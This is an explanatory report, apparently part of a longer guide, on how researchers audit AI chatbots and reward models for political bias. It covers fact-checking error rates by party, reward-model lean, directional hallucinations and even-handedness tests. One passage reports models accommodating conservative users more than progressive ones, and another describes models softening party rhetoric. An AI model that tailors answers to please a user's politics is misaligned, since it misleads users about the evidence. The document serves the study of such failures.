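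The study is more useful as a warning about how auditors word their questions. When asked directly about a party's position, GPT-4o was right 89.5% of the time if the correct answer was "yes" but only 63.6% if it was "no". If the correct answer was "no" more often for one party than for another, auditors could mistake this tendency to answer "yes" for political bias.

### Error rates by party are still scarce

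None of these audits reports detection and false-alarm rates for each party's claims among its main results, and few audits of current models do. Most of these audits also tested models that their developers have since replaced, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

The best-controlled recent test varied the poster's job rather than their party. On October 10, 2026, AlDahoul and Zaki sent 800 PolitiFact claims to seven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They kept each claim the same and changed only the job in the poster's profile, for example from line cook to vice president of a logistics company. None of the seven models treated claims from people with lower-status jobs more sceptically. The only clear effect was in Claude Haiku 4.5, which was more lenient towards them by 0.6 points on a 100-point scale.

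All seven models, however, judged a claim more likely to be false if fact-checkers had rated two of the poster's earlier posts false. Current models evidently consider who is speaking to some extent, so an evaluator should not assume that they ignore party. The same design would work for party labels, and AlDahoul and Zaki cite a public code repository that already swaps them on claims from LIAR.

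The table shows which checks each audit performed.

| Audit | Who chose the claims | Reference labels | Detection and false-alarm rates | Comparison by political side | Swap test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *@Grok Is This True?* | X users | Human fact-checkers, on a small sample | Too few labelled posts to compare parties | Verdicts by poster's party | No |
| Wack and Warren | X users | None, but Perplexity gave a second opinion | No | No | No |
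| *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* | PolitiFact | PolitiFact, taken as correct | Combined score only | Sources cited, not verdicts | No |
| He and colleagues | Researchers, balanced by truth and party | Fact-checking sites, Reuters and the Associated Press | Accuracy on true and false headlines, parties pooled | Between the two bots | No |
| Loru and colleagues | Researchers, with equal samples by leaning and rating | NewsGuard, with a second rater for some sites | Yes, for outlets | By outlet's leaning | No |
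| Lachenmaier and colleagues | Wahl-O-Mat | The parties' own answers | Detection only | By party discussed | No |
| NewsGuard | NewsGuard, false claims only | NewsGuard | Detection only | No | No |
| AlDahoul and Zaki | PolitiFact, filtered by the researchers | PolitiFact | Not by party | No | Yes, for the poster's job |

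## Judging open-ended answers and training signals

Chatbots usually answer political questions with several paragraphs rather than a verdict of true or false. An answer about the minimum wage may contain a dozen facts, a judgement about fairness and a choice of what to mention first. Detection and false-alarm rates apply only to the facts. An evaluator who scores the whole answer for "bias" can therefore mistake an accurate answer for a partisan one, or miss a slant that comes entirely from emphasis. Developers face the same problem during training when they use one model to score another's answers.

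### Sorting the statements

The evaluator should first split the answer into single statements and sort them into three kinds:

- Checkable: "The federal minimum wage rose to $7.25 an hour in 2009."
- Value-laden: "Anyone who works full time deserves a comfortable life."
- Mixed: "Raising the minimum wage is unfair, because it destroys jobs."

Evaluators can put checkable statements through the tests already described, including mirrored claims. A value-laden statement has no correct label, so they can only check whether the model treats the opposing value the same way. They have to split a mixed statement into its factual and value-laden parts. For example, evidence can address whether a higher minimum wage destroys jobs, but not whether job losses would make it unfair.

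Even factual claims can be hard to judge consistently. In *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), experts judged both the factual claims in chatbots' answers about the news and the neutrality of whole answers. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.72 on neutrality but only 0.39 on whether a claim was supported. They mostly disagreed about how strict to be. For example, if an answer says that "most states" hold some view of the UN Security Council, one expert may want a count and another may accept a few prominent cases.

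An answer can also favour one side without making any false or value-laden statements, for example by listing three drawbacks of a policy and one benefit. One way to measure such framing is to ask narrow yes-or-no questions instead of "Is this biased?" Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, gave three models short passages on what German and Dutch parties stood for in the 2025 elections and asked the models to explain each party's position. A panel of AI judges then answered questions such as whether the explanation praised the position, criticised it or softened the party's language.

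The models rarely praised or criticised, but they did soften harsh language, and in Germany GPT-5.4 softened it most. The far-right AfD lost the most of its rhetoric, and it also gained the most when the researchers hid the party names. It is hard to tell whom softening favours, because it misrepresents a party that chose harsh words but may also make that party more appealing to moderate voters. The judges also agreed less about softening than about the other framing questions.

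### A political lean in reward models

During training, a language model generates several answers to a question and a reward model scores them. Training then makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the reward model gives higher scores to one side's opinions, the language model may learn to produce them more often.

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, asked whether training a reward model only to recognise truth would give it a political lean. They trained three sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each size was trained separately on each of four sets of true and false answers: facts from Wikipedia, science questions, questions that invite common misconceptions, and simple facts and falsehoods written by other AI models. They removed the political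 content they found in these sets.

They then had the twelve reward models score 13,855 pairs of political statements. GPT-3.5 Turbo had written each pair, one statement left-leaning and the other right-leaning, on the same topic and in a similar style. Eleven of the twelve models gave the left-leaning statements a higher average score, and the gap was usually wider for larger models. These results are weaker evidence than twelve independent experiments would be, because the models all scored the same pairs and had been trained on the same text.

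The lean varied by topic. Adding up the coefficients in the researchers' regression gives left-leaning statements an advantage of 0.23 points on labour unions, 0.11 on renewable energy and 0.07 on climate change, and right-leaning statements an advantage of 0.15 on the death penalty and 0.03 on taxes.

Fulay and colleagues also tested three published reward models that other developers had trained on people's preferences between answers. All three leaned left, and the largest leaned furthest, but the models differed in training data and methods as well as size. Of the fifteen topics in the regression, these models favoured the right only on taxes.

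### What could explain the lean

Political content left in the training sets is unlikely to have caused the lean. A keyword search found such content in about 2% of the misconception questions and under 1% of the other sets, and the lean appeared even after the researchers had removed it. A second search, using GPT-3.5 on a sample from each set, also found very little.

Style is harder to rule out. If words such as "not" were more common both in false answers and in right-leaning statements, a reward model could learn to mark down the word. To test this, the researchers trained a simple model that uses only sequences of up to three words. It reproduced the left lean on the simple facts written by AI, so style may well explain that part of the result. On the other three sets, its scores had no clear relation to those of the larger models. But this simple model can't detect tone, which may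 also differ between the two sides. For example, one left-leaning statement says that investing in clean energy will create jobs, while its right-leaning counterpart criticises clean-energy subsidies for distorting the market and wasting money. A reward model that had learned to prefer constructive sentences would score the left-leaning statement higher, even if it had learned no preference between energy policies.

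Many of the "opinions" also make factual claims. Both statements in the clean-energy pair, for example, predict what a policy will do, and the evidence may support one prediction better than the other. If so, a truth-trained model should score the better-supported statement higher. Other pairs are almost purely about values, such as whether abortion should be a woman's choice or a crime. The researchers did not report separate results for the two kinds. Having a panel balanced by party sort the pairs and then recalculating the lean on the pure-value ones would take little work. Any lean that remained could not come from one side having the facts right.

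In *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, Thilo Hagendorff cites the study to argue that developers should expect such a lean. In his view, a model trained for honesty will follow expert consensus, which right-wing positions contradict more often. A model trained to be harmless will give more weight to harm and fairness, which matter most to the left, than to loyalty, authority and tradition. He argues that calling the result a bias means objecting to honesty and harmlessness.

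The results by topic support only part of this argument. If respect for scientific consensus caused the lean, it should be strongest on climate change, but in the truth-trained models the lean on labour unions was more than three times as large. Those models also had no harmlessness training. The argument fits the preference-trained models better, because their lean was largest on climate change and animal rights. But a developer who rewards concern for harm over respect for tradition has still made a political choice. Conservatives may reasonably object to that choice, even though it isn't ideological bias in the sense of judging equal evidence unequally.

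The remaining explanation is that the models absorbed an association during pretraining on huge amounts of text. If carefully sourced writing in that text also tends to be left-leaning, training a model to reward careful sourcing could make it reward left-leaning writing too. The evidence on pretraining is mixed. Earlier research that Fulay and colleagues cite found that models leaned somewhat to the right before any further training. But David Rozado's *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) found that such models wrote mostly left-leaning policy recommendations, though the skew was generally milder than in finished chatbots.

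In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) trained classifiers to detect from a model's internal activity whether it was processing a true or a false statement, using only uncontroversial facts. When they told the model to respond as a liberal or a conservative, the same classifiers gave politically slanted ratings of controversial statements. A signal learned from neutral facts can therefore become politically slanted when the context changes.

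The researchers' main model, Llama 3.1 8B, showed no link between how "liberal" a word was and how "good" it was (a correlation of 0.02) when it was not told to respond as a liberal or a conservative. Telling it to respond as a liberal raised the correlation to 0.75, and telling it to respond as a conservative reversed it. This counts against a fixed association between "liberal" and "good" in that model, but the researchers did not test Pythia or train any reward models.

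Later studies have mostly tested related questions instead of repeating the experiment. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) put the Wahl-O-Mat's questions to several models and also found the strongest lean towards left-wing parties in the larger ones. That doesn't identify the cause, because larger models learn both more facts and more associations. It would be more useful to train reward models on a goal unrelated to truth, such as preferring formal prose, and have them score the same pairs. If those models leaned left too, training for truth would not be the cause.

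### The direction of invented sentences

The direction of a model's errors matters as well as their number, as with changed verdicts in a swap test. Two equally accurate models can make mistakes that favour different sides. Invented content is an especially informative kind of error because it did not come from the source the model was given.

Wang, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Hallucinations*, applied this idea to 21,727 American political news articles from 2012 to 2022. Their procedure had four steps:

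1. Llama 3 8B wrote one neutral question about each article.
2. Four models (Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini) answered it, using only the article.
3. A detector compared each sentence of the answers with the article and marked those that the article contradicted or did not support. These made up between 8% of sentences for GPT-4o mini and 21% for DeepSeek.
4. A classifier labelled the invented sentences left or right, for articles from left-leaning and right-leaning sources.

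The classifier labelled 67.5% of the invented sentences left-leaning, and 63.2% even when the article came from a right-leaning source. Wang and colleagues tested these results against 50%, the share they would expect from a model with no lean, and concluded that the models lean left when they make things up.

The comparison with 50% assumes that the classifier makes equally many mistakes in each direction. It had learned from whole news articles but had to classify single sentences written by chatbots. It also had no neutral category, so it had to label even a bland sentence about a vote count left or right. Its F1 score was 0.74. Wang and colleagues correctly point out that random errors would only hide a lean, but lopsided errors can create the appearance of one. For example, a classifier that recognises 92% of left-leaning texts and 57% of right-leaning ones also has an F1 of about 0.74,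 and it would label 67.5% of an even mixture left-leaning, which is exactly the overall result. Nothing shows that the classifier was this lopsided, but the researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out unequal accuracy.

Another reason for caution is that the classifier's labels differed little between left-leaning and right-leaning sources. The results imply that it labelled about 70% of the invented sentences left-leaning when the source leaned left, and about 63% when the source leaned right. Either the source's politics had almost no effect on what the models invented, or the classifier could barely tell the two sides apart in single sentences.

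The models' supported sentences would make a much better benchmark than 50%. Like the invented sentences, they are short, come from the same chatbots and concern the same articles, but their content comes from the source. If the classifier labeled 62% of the supported sentences from right-leaning articles as left-leaning, the 63% for invented sentences would show almost no drift, whereas if it labeled 40% that way, the drift would be 23 points. The main results do not include this comparison, although the researchers already have the sentences needed to make it.

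This problem affects one of their analyses less because it compares invented sentences with one another. In DeepSeek, and more weakly in Llama, the classifier labelled an invented sentence left-leaning more often when the model had been less certain of its wording. Mistral did not show this pattern. Overusing the label "left" would not by itself produce the pattern, but a difference in topic between the more and less certain sentences might.

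A sentence marked as invented may still be true, because the detector marked anything the article did not support, including background facts the model may have known. An evaluator would have to fact-check a sample of the marked sentences to learn whether the false ones favor one political side.

### Tests of even-handedness

Developers and researchers have also built tests for neutrality. Anthropic published one in 2025 that uses paired prompts, which ask about the same topic from opposite ideological perspectives. Harris, Corra and colleagues used its 1,350 pairs in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), with an AI grader scoring even-handedness, refusals and hedging. The test can detect a known problem. A small Llama model scored 82% for even-handedness when told to be unbiased, but about 50% after the researchers trained it on articles written from various partisan viewpoints.

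Comparing paired answers reveals differences that a single answer doesn't show. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* gives an example in which GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to write a "blanket attack" on Islam and offered a narrower critique instead. Either answer might look reasonable alone. The same paper describes OpenAI's 2025 evaluation, which defines bias through five techniques and checks for them in one answer at a time. That can catch a loaded phrase, but it could miss a difference in how readily a model helps each side.

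Paired prompts that reveal the user's politics can miss a model's default lean. Törnberg and Schimmel found that models accommodate conservative users far more than progressive ones. A model that leans left by default could therefore look even-handed by giving both users in a pair answers that suit their views, while still giving left-leaning answers to people who don't reveal theirs.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, define the neutral answer to a controversial question by how much each side approves of it. No other answer could win more approval from one side without losing some from the other, and the two sides' approval is as close to equal as possible. They asked 7,434 Americans to state their positions on issues such as abortion and gun control and to rate AI answers to questions taken from Reddit.

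GPT-5.4's ordinary answers received average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.72 from the more liberal side of each issue and 0.60 from the more conservative side. When the researchers told it to write one paragraph for each side, the averages were 0.69 and 0.68. Grok's ordinary answers were also balanced, at 0.61 and 0.60, but there was nearly always another answer that one side liked more and the other liked no less. Equal ratings alone would therefore be a poor standard, since an answer that everyone dislikes equally would meet it.

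NewsBench, by Wilde and colleagues at the evaluation group Forum AI, sorts prompts before judging neutrality. It applies different standards to factual questions, questions with a loaded premise, questions about what should be done, and requests to argue a position. It also scores factual accuracy separately. The table gives results for models available in May 2026.

| Model | Answers rated neutral | Answers with no false claim | Lean of the non-neutral answers |
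|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 75% | 4.9 left for each one right |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82% | 59% | 12.7 left for each one right |
| GPT-5.5 | 75% | 91% | 15.5 left for each one right |
| Grok 4.3 | 70% | 57% | 4.2 right for each one left |

GPT-5.5 was the most accurate of the four but only third in neutrality, a difference that a single combined score would have hidden. Its accuracy may be somewhat overstated because the AI judge that checked the claims ran partly on GPT-5.5.

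The last column shows the direction of errors and, like the invented sentences, needs a benchmark. An answer can fail the neutrality test by overcorrecting a false premise in the user's question. Suppose a model overcorrects 10% of false premises, whichever side they favour, and the test contains 150 that favour the right and 50 that favour the left. The model will produce 15 answers that lean left and 5 that lean right, a ratio of three to one, although it treats both sides alike. Wilde and colleagues added prompts to balance the set, so this kind of imbalance can't easily explain a ratio of 15 to one. Reporting the ratio separately for each type of prompt would settle whether it does.

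### When the evidence favours one side

A test that rewards symmetry can encourage false balance, which means presenting two claims as equally well supported when they aren't. For example, if one user asks why humans are the main cause of recent global warming and another asks why natural cycles are, the test could reward a model for defending both claims equally, even though the evidence strongly supports the first.

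| What the model does | Even-handedness score | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Explains the first claim and corrects the second | Fails | Right both times |
| Argues for each claim with equal confidence | Passes | Wrong on the second |
| Tells both users that scientists are evenly divided | Passes | Wrong both times |

If 10 of 100 pairs were like this one, a truthful model that was even-handed on every other pair would score 90%, while a model that argued whatever it was asked to would score 100%. On Anthropic's pairs, *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* reports 90% for GPT-5.5, 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 98% for a small model its researchers trained for consistency. We can't tell whether 98% is better than 90% without knowing how many of the pairs are about settled facts.

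The wording of the request also matters. If both users ask for a speech for a school debate, a model can fairly write both speeches, because neither user is asking what is true. NewsBench counts carrying out such a request as neutral and refusing it as a failure.

Approval from both sides can mislead in the same way. Suppose an accurate answer about warming gets 0.9 from one side and 0.4 from the other, while an answer calling the science unsettled gets 0.6 from each. Given only these two answers, the balanced-approval rule picks the inaccurate one. Stray and colleagues avoided this by choosing issues that depend on values, such as whether to tax carbon, rather than factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. They suspect that having to satisfy both sides would also encourage accuracy on factual questions, but they have not tested this.

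The danger is greater when symmetry becomes a training signal. For part of the consistency training, the researchers generated one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer on each topic, and gave the highest reward to answers midway between them. If one answer attributed nearly all recent warming to humans and the other almost none, an answer attributing about half to them would earn the highest reward. The researchers accept that the midpoint is not necessarily the consensus, but say their method targets only the contested gap between the two sides and leaves consensus positions alone. A developer should test this by comparing the model's factual claims before and after training.

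Forum AI's framework, as described in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), treats false equivalence between strongly and weakly supported claims as a fault. This is a better rule than symmetry for factual questions, but someone has to decide which claims are strongly supported. A panel could be as overconfident as PolitiFact was about the origin of COVID-19. Goldfarb and colleagues recruit experts with different political views and acknowledge that expert consensus is not the same as truth. However, the full decision rules are proprietary, so outsiders can't check how the panel separated strongly supported claims from weakly supported ones.

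An evaluator can apply the rule more openly by recording, before the test, how strong the evidence is for each side of every pair, along with the date and sources. Pairs with one-sided evidence should count toward the accuracy score, and pairs that depend on values should count toward the even-handedness score. US federal buyers need both scores because their rules require truth-seeking as well as neutrality. If raters from the two parties can't agree on how strong the evidence is, the evaluator should report the pair separately rather than let one side decide which score it counts toward.
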